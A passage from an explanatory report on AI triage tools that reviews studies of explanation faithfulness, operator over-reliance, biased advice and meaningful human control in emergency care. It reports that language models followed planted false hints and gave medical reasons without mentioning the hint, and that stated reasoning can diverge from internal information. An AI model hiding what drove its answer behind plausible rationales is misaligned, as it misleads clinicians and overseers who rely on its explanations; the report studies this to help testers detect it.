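The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 64 answers about two conditions. The tool rated the urgency too low in 28 of 32 answers about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis, and it made no such mistake in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Its explanations don't always contradict its advice. Several mention that the patient could speak in full sentences or keep down fluids, so the tool may have weighed the evidence badly rather than given advice that didn't match its reasons, but a reader can't tell which from the text.

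The answer format can also affect the recommendation. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on their own asthma case. When the models had to answer by choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency option in 10 of 75 attempts. When these three could answer freely, they recommended emergency care all 75 times. The two Claude models recommended emergency care in both formats.

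On the original study's four emergency cases, however, the effect was reversed, with six models under-triaging 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% in free text. Every under-triaged free-text answer recommended care on the same day, which the scoring counted as C. Many also included advice to go to hospital if a further check turned out badly, which a single letter can't express. A tool that shows a coloured category next to free text could have the same problem, and the medic would have to guess which to follow.

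*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of where the split occurs between the information inside a model and the answer it gives. The researchers examined the internal activity of three small open models. From a model's activity while it processed a case, a simple classifier could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether the case was an emergency. When the model chose its multiple-choice answer, the medical features that the researchers tracked were inactive. In two of the models, over 91% of the influence they measured came from features linked to the multiple-choice format. They tracked only a few medical features, so medical information could have reached the choice by another route.

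A model's free-text explanation can still fail to match its internal information or its final recommendation. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier using the internal activity of a small model separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a smaller mismatch in cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. Results from small models and cancer cases may not carry over to a large triage model, but a developer should test for these mismatches.

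A language model is safer when it only rewords reasons that another method has calculated. For casualty A, the software could give the language model her category and the three findings that raised her score, then reject any sentence that mentions something else. *TRIAGE* reports a related check, which looked for values in the rationales that were absent from the patient's record. That check would catch an invented blood pressure but miss a true fact that played no part in the recommendation, such as casualty A's age, so the software should compare the text with the inputs that the triage model used, not the whole record.

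### Checking that an explanation is faithful

The most direct way to test an explanation is to delete the inputs it names. If it gives heart rate as a reason, the tester removes or changes the heart rate and runs the model again. In the invented formula, removing casualty A's fast pulse lowers her log-odds by exactly 1.2. For a heat map, the tester covers the highlighted area, then an equally large area elsewhere, and compares the effects. It would be worth covering the background in ATRACT's arm-injury clips. The cover can itself distort the network's output, because the training data included no soldiers with grey squares over them, so testers should try several ways of filling the gap.

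The test should measure the score as well as the category. Suppose casualty B has all of casualty A's findings and also doesn't obey commands. Her probability is 92%, and she remains immediate whichever single finding the tester deletes. If the tester looks only at the category, none of her findings will seem to have mattered, although all four did.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three language models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 medical exam questions. They blanked out one step of the stated reasoning at a time, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the other 90% of what they wrote, because some of those steps may have been redundant, like casualty B's findings.

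Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They added a false hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is option B", and the models chose the hinted wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. They gave medical reasons instead. The experiment used 2025 models and exam questions, but similar hints are common in emergencies. A caller may say that it's probably just stress, or an earlier crew may have written "anxious" on the form. Testers can add a misleading remark like these and check whether the explanation mentions it when the recommendation changes.

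Randomising the model tests whether the explanation depends on it at all. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If a heat map still outlines the soldier, it was tracing shapes in the picture, not showing what the model had learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that some popular methods failed, while Grad-CAM passed. Passing shows only that the map responds to the model's weights, and the map can still mislead the viewer. To test a written explanation, the tester can change the category from "immediate" to "delayed" before the language model explains it. If the text defends both categories with equal confidence, the medic can't use it to judge whether the category is right.

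The easiest test is to repeat the run. The same casualty should get the same reasons each time, and harmless changes in wording shouldn't alter them. A formula passes automatically, while language models and sampled Shapley values may not. But an explanation can be stable and still be wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested language models on 150 medical exam questions, found that models could answer consistently while giving reasoning they had made up afterwards, and that correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than incorrect ones. A developer who checks explanations only where the tool was right, or only by running it twice, could therefore miss the worst ones.

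## Showing the explanation to an operator who has little time

Even an explanation that passes every test of faithfulness has no effect if the operator doesn't read it. This happened in a November 2020 simulation at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, where van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals to sort patients in a hospital overwhelmed by a pandemic. Their paper calls the participants ambulance nurses, but its methods section describes four people who had done triage as volunteers and three who worked in hospitals.

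The participants had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There weren't enough beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each participant first sorted 16 patients alone. Three rounds with the software followed, always in this order, although one participant had to skip the second because of a technical problem:

1. The software gave advice, and the participant decided.
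2. The software divided the patients between itself and the participant, who could change the division.
3. The software made every decision, based on values the participant had stated in a questionnaire, while the participant watched.

Over these rounds, the software offered confidence levels, lists of the patient features that had mattered, and contrastive explanations, which give the reasons for choosing one option over another. The participants made little use of any of them. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another said of the last round, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Yet in interviews afterwards, all the participants called the explanations useful.

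Van der Waa and colleagues suggest two reasons, time pressure and too much trust in the software. The last round supports the first reason, since five of the seven did read explanations when they had no decisions to make. The advice round supports the second. When the advice differed from their own opinion, many participants changed their decision because they assumed it represented what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The researchers had actually collected the advice from ten people without medical expertise. One sentence in the training could have corrected this mistake, which a list of patient features wouldn't have done.

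With only seven participants, the simulation can't show how common this behaviour is. It tested how people used explanations but not whether explanations improved decisions, because no group worked without them. Designers may still find it useful that participants mostly opened an explanation when they disagreed with the software. Participants also liked the estimated survival chances shown next to each option, and five of them missed having these figures in the following round. They apparently read the numbers beside the decision even when they didn't read a paragraph of explanation.

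### One screen for casualty A

Designers have to decide which information an operator needs before acting, which to show only when the operator taps for it, and which the operator should have learned weeks earlier.

| When | What the operator gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Category, two or three decisive findings, how close the decision was, missing or old readings, a mark that the output comes from AI | A few seconds for every casualty |
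| On request | Findings that pointed the other way, other changes that would alter the category, earlier readings, the picture or recording itself | A free hand and perhaps ten seconds |
| In training | Error rates, how the developers chose the threshold, what the tool ignores, practice with wrong recommendations | Hours away from other work, and refreshers |

The invented formula rates casualty A as immediate, but only just, because she would be delayed with a pulse of 120 or less. Her screen could look like this:

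| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Top, in large letters on red | IMMEDIATE |
| Reasons | Breathing 32. Pulse 124. Can't walk. |
| Certainty | Borderline: delayed if pulse is 120 or less. Check pulse. |
| Data | All readings under 1 minute old. Bleeding not assessed. |
| Source | AI recommendation, not confirmed |
| Buttons | Confirm / Change / More |

A medic reading at an ordinary speed of four words a second needs about two seconds for the category and reasons, and seven or eight for the whole message. A medic in a hurry can stop after the reasons. The category appears as a word as well as a colour because many men can't easily tell red from green, and night-vision goggles usually show everything in one colour.

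"Borderline" needs a fixed meaning, such as that a sensor error within the expected range would change the casualty's category. Suppose the pulse sensor can be wrong by five beats per minute and the breathing sensor by two breaths. If a five-beat error would change casualty A's category but a two-breath error would not, the screen prompts the medic to check only her pulse. If the pulse sensor falls off, the top line should give both possible categories and the pulse rate that separates them.

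The data line distinguishes missing inputs, such as a pulse that hasn't been measured, from factors the formula leaves out, such as bleeding. Even with a complete set of readings, the formula's result doesn't account for bleeding. The warning about this is the same for every casualty, and medics will soon stop noticing it, so the training should cover it too. Readings also need a time limit. If the medic hasn't measured casualty A's pulse again after, say, ten minutes, the screen should show the old value in grey and prompt the medic to re-triage.

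The source line should change to the medic's name and the time once she confirms the category. Otherwise a colleague who takes over can't tell whether anyone has examined the casualty. The same problem arises when somebody copies the recommendation onto a paper tag, so the tag needs a box marked "AI only".

*Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction* (Wallstén, Axton and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish prototype with many of these elements. It is a tablet for ambulance crews that shows a triage colour, a confidence level in five steps, and findings for and against a serious condition, ranked by influence. Below these, it lists the missing measurements that would help most, and the crew can enter them there. Seven ambulance clinicians tried it on two written cases: a car crash, which crews tend to over-triage, and an 80-year-old woman's fall, which they tend to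 under-triage.

All seven said they needed to see the reasons for a prediction to trust it. They particularly liked the list of missing data, which reminded them of things they had forgotten to measure. Some needed a hint to tell the findings for and against apart, so the labels need to be plainer, such as "makes it worse" and "makes it better". Some also trusted the model less because it used few findings, even though five to seven can be enough for an accurate prediction. Adding findings just to reassure people would slow everybody down, and Wallstén and colleagues suggest explaining the short list in training instead.

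The prototype study tested what clinicians thought of an explanation, not whether they made better decisions with it. It also found that the crews the designers accompanied entered most of their data after triaging the patient. A recommendation that depends on typed data would therefore arrive too late, however well it was explained. *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction in Ambulance IT-systems* (Wallsten and Axton, 2023), the thesis behind the prototype, adds that one Swedish region still hands most ambulance data to the hospital on paper.

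### A number, a word or a colour for confidence

The formula gives casualty A a 67% probability of needing a life-saving intervention. If the screen showed "67%" beside "IMMEDIATE", a medic could take it for the chance that the category is right, or for a score of how badly the casualty is hurt. Even a well-calibrated number therefore needs a label. Words are quicker to read, but people attach very different probabilities to a word like "likely". "Borderline: check pulse" avoids most of this ambiguity because it states what to do next.

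A colour is the quickest explanation to read, but a Swedish trial shows that it may achieve little. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. When one became free, the dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of the situations, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. Before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher could click for details and talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

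The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, using the first measurements taken after the ambulance arrived. The trial covered 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients:

| | Ambulance went to the patient with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the marking | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the marking | 68.3% |
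| If dispatchers had always followed the marking (calculated) | 72.2% |

The software nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points. The result is fragile because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed for filling in missing data could raise it above that limit. They also stopped the study before reaching the planned 1,500 situations.

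The colour was informative, since dispatchers who always followed the software would have been right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones. But the dispatchers followed it almost equally often, in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones. They may have read red as "very ill", its meaning elsewhere in triage. Or they may have had no reason to treat the colours differently, since someone had to get the ambulance and even the orange markings were probably a little better than the dispatchers' unaided choices. Showing low confidence is useful mainly when the operator can do something about it, such as measuring again or calling the patient back.

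Spangler's trial tested the tool, not an explanation. Everyone who saw the marking also saw its colour, and the trial did not compare a group that got reasons with a group that got none.

### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit psychologists call anchoring. A medic who reads "DELAYED" before she looks at the casualty may look less carefully. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until she has entered her own category.

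Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this with members of the public (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2023). Participants solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%, always with a short reason. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with an on-screen countdown. The accuracy score gives half a point for the inferior medicine, and over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

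| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no advice | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No countdown, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no advice | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Countdown, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a countdown, the order made little difference. With a countdown, people who saw the advice first followed far more bad recommendations, but they were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and about as accurate overall. Across thirty casualties, 14 seconds each would add up to seven minutes. These figures can't be applied directly to triage, because participants were solving puzzles with all the information on the screen. A medic who looks up from the tablet can find information the software doesn't have, so judging for herself first might be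 more valuable than it was in the experiment.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors are over-triage or under-triage, and a casualty wrongly called minor may wait a long time before anyone notices the mistake. It therefore makes sense for the tool to show an "immediate" recommendation at once, but to ask for the medic's own category before showing a lower one. The medic would soon work out that a withheld recommendation is a low one, so the tool should also withhold a few of the immediate ones, although this takes extra time.

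When robots reach casualties before the medics do, as RoboScout's do, the system has to give its advice first because nobody has seen the casualties yet. The tablet can still use the pins to guide the medic. Once she reaches a casualty, it can show only the measurements until she has chosen a triage category.

### Alerts, silent displays and speech

An alert interrupts the operator, while a silent display informs her only when she looks at it. The interruption is worth it if a casualty is getting worse and nobody is watching. Too many interruptions cause alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding because most alerts are irrelevant.

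Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose wearable devices check thirty casualties once a minute, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 1,800 checks and about 18 false alarms an hour. If two casualties deteriorate in that hour and the devices catch both, about nine out of ten alarms are false. In the Copenhagen trial, more than four out of five alerts were false. Adding reasons to each alarm would help the medic dismiss the false ones faster, but she would still have to stop and read about 18 of them an hour.

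If the device waits for two abnormal readings in a row before sounding an alert, false alarms almost disappear, provided that the errors are independent. Often they aren't, because a loose sensor keeps producing bad readings. Waiting also delays the alert by a minute, which is acceptable for a slowly rising pulse but not for a casualty who has stopped breathing. A sensible compromise is to sound an alert only when a casualty moves to a more urgent category or stops breathing, and to update everything else silently.

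Wallstén's prototype sent a notification whenever its prediction changed. Most of the clinicians ignored these until they had finished filling in the current page. That is probably the right behaviour for a small change in risk, but a designer can't count on a notification being read when it appears. Spangler's dispatchers pressed a button to ask for the recommendation when they had to choose. This may be one reason they followed it so often, although their task also differed from Copenhagen's in many other ways.

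In emergency departments, the recommendation can appear without an alert in the form that the nurse already has to complete, which is roughly how TriageGO works. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that three American emergency departments moved patients through faster after introducing it. The study compared the periods before and after, so other changes may have contributed, and some of the tool's developers took part. Because it evaluated the tool as a whole, a buyer can't tell from it whether the nurses read any reasons, or whether they would have done just as well with only a number from 1 to 5.

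Spoken explanations are attractive when a medic has both hands on a wound. "Immediate. Breathing thirty-two, pulse one twenty-four, can't walk" takes about five seconds to say, but she can't skim it or go back to a word she missed. Helicopters and screaming drown it out. A dispatcher is already listening to a caller, so she needs a screen. Casualties can also overhear a loudspeaker, and nobody should learn from a tablet that they are expectant. An earpiece would avoid most of these problems if it announced only the name or number of a casualty whose category has become more urgent. The reasons would be on the screen for the medic to read when she has a hand free.

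### When reasons make a mistake look right

If a medic reads "Breathing 32. Pulse 124. Can't walk", she can check all three, and if they are true, she will probably accept the category. But true reasons can support a wrong category, because they direct her only to what the tool considered, and she may miss the blood soaking into the ground under the casualty's back. The more convincing the reasons are, the sooner she stops looking for anything else. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the model for a cause.

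The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model is a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

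| | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

This experiment tested explanations as well as the tool. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary by the British charity Patient Safety Learning, concludes that the explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions. The biased model did 2.3 points less damage with explanations, but the difference could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The explanations also didn't make the harm measurably worse, which counts against the strongest warnings about persuasion.

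The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that revealed the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw these faithful explanations and still followed the bad advice. They may not have known what a suspicious heat map looks like, or they may have assumed that the model had detected something in the bones that they couldn't see. A sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would have been harder to miss. The clinicians had no countdown, so a medic with twenty seconds would presumably do no better.

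A smaller experiment suggests the same about models that work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a systematic review that describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but the extra gain wasn't statistically significant. In another study in that review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. People can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as the TNO participants' answers also suggest.

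Other studies are more favourable but omit cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested several types of explanation, but only with correct advice. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will always look good in such a test, but it could do harm when the AI makes a mistake.

### Slowing the operator down where it matters

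Most remedies for over-reliance, such as asking for the operator's own answer first, take time because they make people think before they accept the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested forced pauses with a simulated AI assistant. Members of the public used it to answer science questions, and doctors used it to make diagnoses from symptoms. People's trust in the assistant at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether they would rely on it. Inserting pauses when trust was too high reduced over-reliance. On a triage tablet, the software would have to estimate trust from behaviour, such as ten confirmations in a row, each within a second of the pin appearing.

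A task is better than a pause, which gives the medic nothing new to think about and which she may spend waiting for the button to come back. For casualty A, the tablet could require a pulse taken by hand before it accepts a change to "delayed". She can count beats for fifteen seconds and multiply by four, which gives a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice helps only some of them. In an exploratory analysis of their puzzle experiment, Swaroop and colleagues separated participants who often followed bad advice from those who rarely did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the accuracy of the frequent followers from 55% to 70%. It slowed the others without making them more accurate.

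Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, then looked for a quick way to tell the two groups apart. They planted wrong recommendations among the puzzles. After only two of these, they could predict with more than 90% accuracy which group a person would belong to for the rest of the session. When they adapted the display to each group, for instance by hiding uncertain recommendations from heavy followers, the heavy followers became more accurate. The rest did about equally well with every version. The advice came with a reason here too, so the experiments tested when to show help but did not test whether reasons improve it.

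An ambulance service could include two wrong recommendations in each training exercise and talk to the medics who followed them, but no one should plant such errors among real casualties. The result may not hold for other tasks or on other days, since the researchers suspect that over-reliance depends on these as much as on the person. The conditions of the exercise also matter. In the first puzzle experiment of 2023, with 159 people, those who began without a countdown worked faster once it appeared, and kept working that way after it was gone. Careful habits learned without time pressure may therefore not survive the first real emergency, so at least part of the training should take place under pressure.

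In other work at Harvard, software learns from experience which kind of help to show and when. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, people and AI together often did better with this approach than either alone. The software needs to learn from many decisions with known outcomes. A dispatch centre might collect enough of them in a year, but a disaster team never will. A medic under stress may also dislike a screen that behaves differently from one casualty to the next. In a disaster, a fixed rule the medic has practised is probably safer.

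Such a rule could require an extra check only for borderline cases and for low categories based on incomplete data. If that applies to ten of thirty casualties and each check takes fifteen seconds, the checks add two and a half minutes. They wouldn't catch errors like those of Jabbour's model, which was wrong in cases that weren't borderline. The tablet could also prompt the operator to fully examine one in ten green or yellow casualties, chosen at random, as soon as the immediate casualties have been treated. This would give the operator some chance of noticing such errors.

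## Making sure the operator really decides

Extra checks help only if the operator can act on what she finds. A medic may see blood under a casualty marked "delayed" on the tablet and leave the category unchanged, because the next casualty's pin has appeared or because her commander wants a written reason for every change. The record would show that she approved the recommendation, although she disagreed with it.

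### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and lawyers discuss this problem as one of meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine could kill civilians by mistake and nobody could fairly be blamed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that a system must meet to stay under such control.

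The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If heavy bleeding is a reason to treat someone first, the recommendation should change when a casualty starts to bleed heavily. A drone that judges only posture would fail this condition even if a medic watched it constantly.

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human who has what *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls "a proper moral and technical understanding" of it. This person may be a designer or a user, so an engineer in an office could satisfy the condition while the medic has no idea how the tool works. That isn't enough for ATRACT, because its checklist makes the operator responsible for the final judgements.

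Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control. That person may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or influence the result without understanding what the system can and can't do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An army that blamed a medic who had none of these would treat her unfairly, and would probably have trouble convincing a court.

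Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, points out that settling this question means choosing the norms the system follows. A medic may want to help her friend first, while her commander wants the radio operator back on duty and the law allows priority only for medical urgency. These are all human reasons, and a system can't follow them all.

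### Five conditions that someone can check

Nobody can observe "a proper moral understanding" during an exercise. A buyer can, however, check whether the operator has five things that she needs in order to decide:

| What the operator needs | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Feed the tool one wrong reading | She can't find out which reading led to the category |
| Time | Compare the time a review takes with the time available | She confirms faster than anyone can read the screen |
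| Skill | Have her sort casualties without the tool | She can't tell a wrong recommendation from a right one |
| Authority to refuse | Have her reject a recommendation | The ambulance crew still sees the old category |
| No penalty for refusing | Compare what follows a wrong refusal and a wrong acceptance | Only the refusal leads to questions |

The right to refuse an AI's advice is more useful to operators who have the skill to spot its errors. *Do as AI say* reports experiments in which physicians often failed to dismiss wrong diagnostic advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or from a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. A rifleman with a triage sensor would probably accept more errors than a trauma nurse. It may be better to ask him only about things he can judge, such as whether the casualty is bleeding or can walk, and to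 let someone else assign the triage category.

Button design can weaken the medic's authority even if the rules stay the same. If "Confirm" takes one tap and "Change" takes four taps and a typed reason, a busy medic will confirm more often. The two should take about the same effort, and she can give her reason after the emergency. The system also shouldn't treat silence as approval. If a recommendation takes effect after thirty seconds without an answer, the decision is automated whenever the medic is busy with a tourniquet. When she rejects a recommendation, her decision must also reach everyone who acts on the category, including the ambulance crew and the hospital.

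Penalties for overriding the software are harder to find because they are often informal. A nurse who overrides it and is wrong can't defend herself by pointing to its recommendation, as she could if she had followed it. If her manager also receives a list of how often each nurse disagrees with the software, the nurse has a good reason to agree with it.

Having had no real control may not protect her from blame either. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised conference abstract, describes two online experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a patient, who then died. In one, people held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve every decision or only step in when necessary, but much less responsible when she had no part in the decision. In the other, the system either met the tracking and tracing conditions or didn't. When it didn't,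 people put more responsibility on the hospital's board and IT staff, but they held the nurse just as responsible.

The participants were members of the public reading a story, and a court or an employer might judge differently. Still, a hospital should decide before the first accident how it will investigate errors, and should treat wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation the same as wrongly refusing it. Medics should still have to answer for changing or confirming a category without looking at the casualty.

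### A time budget for approvals

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to calculate. Suppose a proper review takes 45 seconds: 8 to read the screen, 15 to count the pulse, 15 to look for bleeding and give a simple command, and 7 to confirm or change the category. The medic also has to treat people, so she can spend only half of each hour on reviews. In those 1,800 seconds, she can do 40 reviews.

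| Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | A full review, with time to spare |
| 40 | 45 | A full review, if the casualties come at even intervals |
| 60 | 30 | Read the screen, count the pulse, press a button |
| 120 | 15 | Read the screen and press a button |
| 360 | 5 | Glance at the category and press a button |

A medic might approve every recommendation at both 20 and 120 an hour, but stop looking at the casualties at the faster rate. A log that records only approvals would not show this change. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that involving a human guarantees nothing if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Triage robots could easily reach such a pace. If they found two dozen casualties in a ten-minute head start, they would send a recommendation every 25 seconds,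 and a medic who could spend half her time on reviews would have about 12 seconds for each.

The operator could review every recommendation in full, but a queue would form. If 60 recommendations arrive in an hour and she completes 40, 20 are still waiting at the end of it. The next casualty in line has then been waiting for about 20 minutes, so the readings behind the recommendation may be out of date.

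Longer explanations make the problem worse. If the screen takes 18 seconds to read instead of 8, the operator can complete only 32 reviews an hour. The extra text would have to prevent enough errors to make up for the eight casualties she no longer reaches.

The most obvious remedy is to add medics. Sixty full reviews an hour take 2,700 seconds, so two medics can manage them if each gives half their time. A lone medic can review just the borderline cases and low categories, and the tablet should mark the rest as unconfirmed. Somebody has to decide in advance that crews may act on those unconfirmed recommendations. A commander who knows the tool's error rates could make that decision and answer for it, which would satisfy the tracing condition better than a medic pressing "Confirm" every few seconds.

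### Three ways to divide the work

In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for COVID-19 patients, researchers at TNO compared three arrangements, including one in which software receives instructions beforehand and then decides. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment.

The 21 participants had no medical background. They played a doctor who sends patients to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. Each round had 16 patients, including more with severe symptoms than intensive care could take. The participants received simplified versions of the official Dutch guidelines and could use their own judgement where these did not settle a case.

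Everyone worked alone first. The researchers then asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and used the answers to build a personal software agent for each participant. Three rounds with software followed in random order:

- **Advice:** the agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the participant decided. The researchers warned that the advice could contain errors.
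- **Divided work:** the participant and the agent shared the patients. The agent handed a patient back if it couldn't find the right kind of bed, or if several patients had similar scores.
- **Autonomy:** the agent decided about everyone, using the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three components and measured each one:

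| Component | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control: the participant feels in control | Questions about overview, time pressure and the distribution of care; satisfaction with four randomly chosen decisions | No significant difference between the rounds |
| Normative control: the team follows outside rules | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse had judged to comply with the guidelines | 54% overall; highest with divided work, then with advice; autonomy no better than working alone |
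| Moral control: the team acts on the participant's own values | Match between each decision and the participant's stated values | Close to zero in every round |

More simulated patients survived in the advice and divided rounds than in the other two. Participants felt less moral burden when the agent decided everything, but they liked the task less, and several said they felt less involved.

The most useful result for a buyer is that participants' ratings of subjective control weren't significantly lower in the autonomous round, even though they couldn't influence a single decision once it had started. This comparison used only 19 people's answers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference. The questions also partly explain the result, because someone can think that the beds were well distributed without having distributed them. But if a hospital only asks its nurses whether they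 feel in control, they could say yes even when the tool gives them no control.

The guideline results favour keeping people involved during the task, but they depend on how good this particular agent was. The agent scored patients one at a time, while according to Van den Bosch and colleagues, many participants looked ahead, for example by sending a very ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone worse. An autonomous agent that planned ahead might also have done better. The nurse, too, had judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left. Practice may explain part of the improvement over the solo round, because that round always came first.

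The researchers acknowledge that the measure of moral control failed. They suspect that direct questions about age or marital status don't make people think hard enough about their values. The autonomous round supports their doubts, because the measure found no match even though the agent calculated its scores from the participant's stated values. The measure was therefore unlikely to detect the same values in a person's decisions.

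### Biased advice and reasons to step in

*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, looked at bias in a pandemic task similar to the one in the TNO experiment, which didn't compare explanations or use deliberately biased agents. In the thesis study, participants made the decisions with advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent, and neither agent explained its advice. Those with the biased agent didn't correct for the bias. Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues published the study as a journal article, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023).

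The Radboud experiment shows that giving a person the final say doesn't remove bias from the outcome. It didn't test whether explanations would have helped the participants, because no group received them. The clinicians in Jabbour's study did get heat maps, and the biased model still misled them.

Changing the form of the advice may work better than explaining it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports that clinicians and non-experts made unbiased decisions without AI. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, they chose police help more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A triage tablet could likewise show "breathing 32, can't walk" without a category. The medic would then have to assign the category herself, which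 takes time, so this suits a nurse with one patient better than a medic with thirty.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople frequently ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. How readily people follow bad advice seems to depend on the tool, the task and the user, so a buyer needs to test the tool on the intended task with the intended users.

An explanation can also tell the operator what is at stake. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people in a simulated firefighting task. As a robot searched a burning building for victims, decisions came up, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the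 participant, who could take over any decision or hand it back.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One handed participants the decisions above 3.5, which were 71% of the total, and the other only those above 5.0, which were 19%. The researchers regarded 4.2 as the right limit because people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with machine decisions at about that point.

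All participants saw messages that gave the situation, the options and the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, another also saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The group that saw the consequences took over more decisions than either of the other groups. With the more independent robot, this difference grew as the decisions became more sensitive. Showing feature contributions, the kind of explanation that SHAP produces, made no measurable difference compared with showing no additional information.

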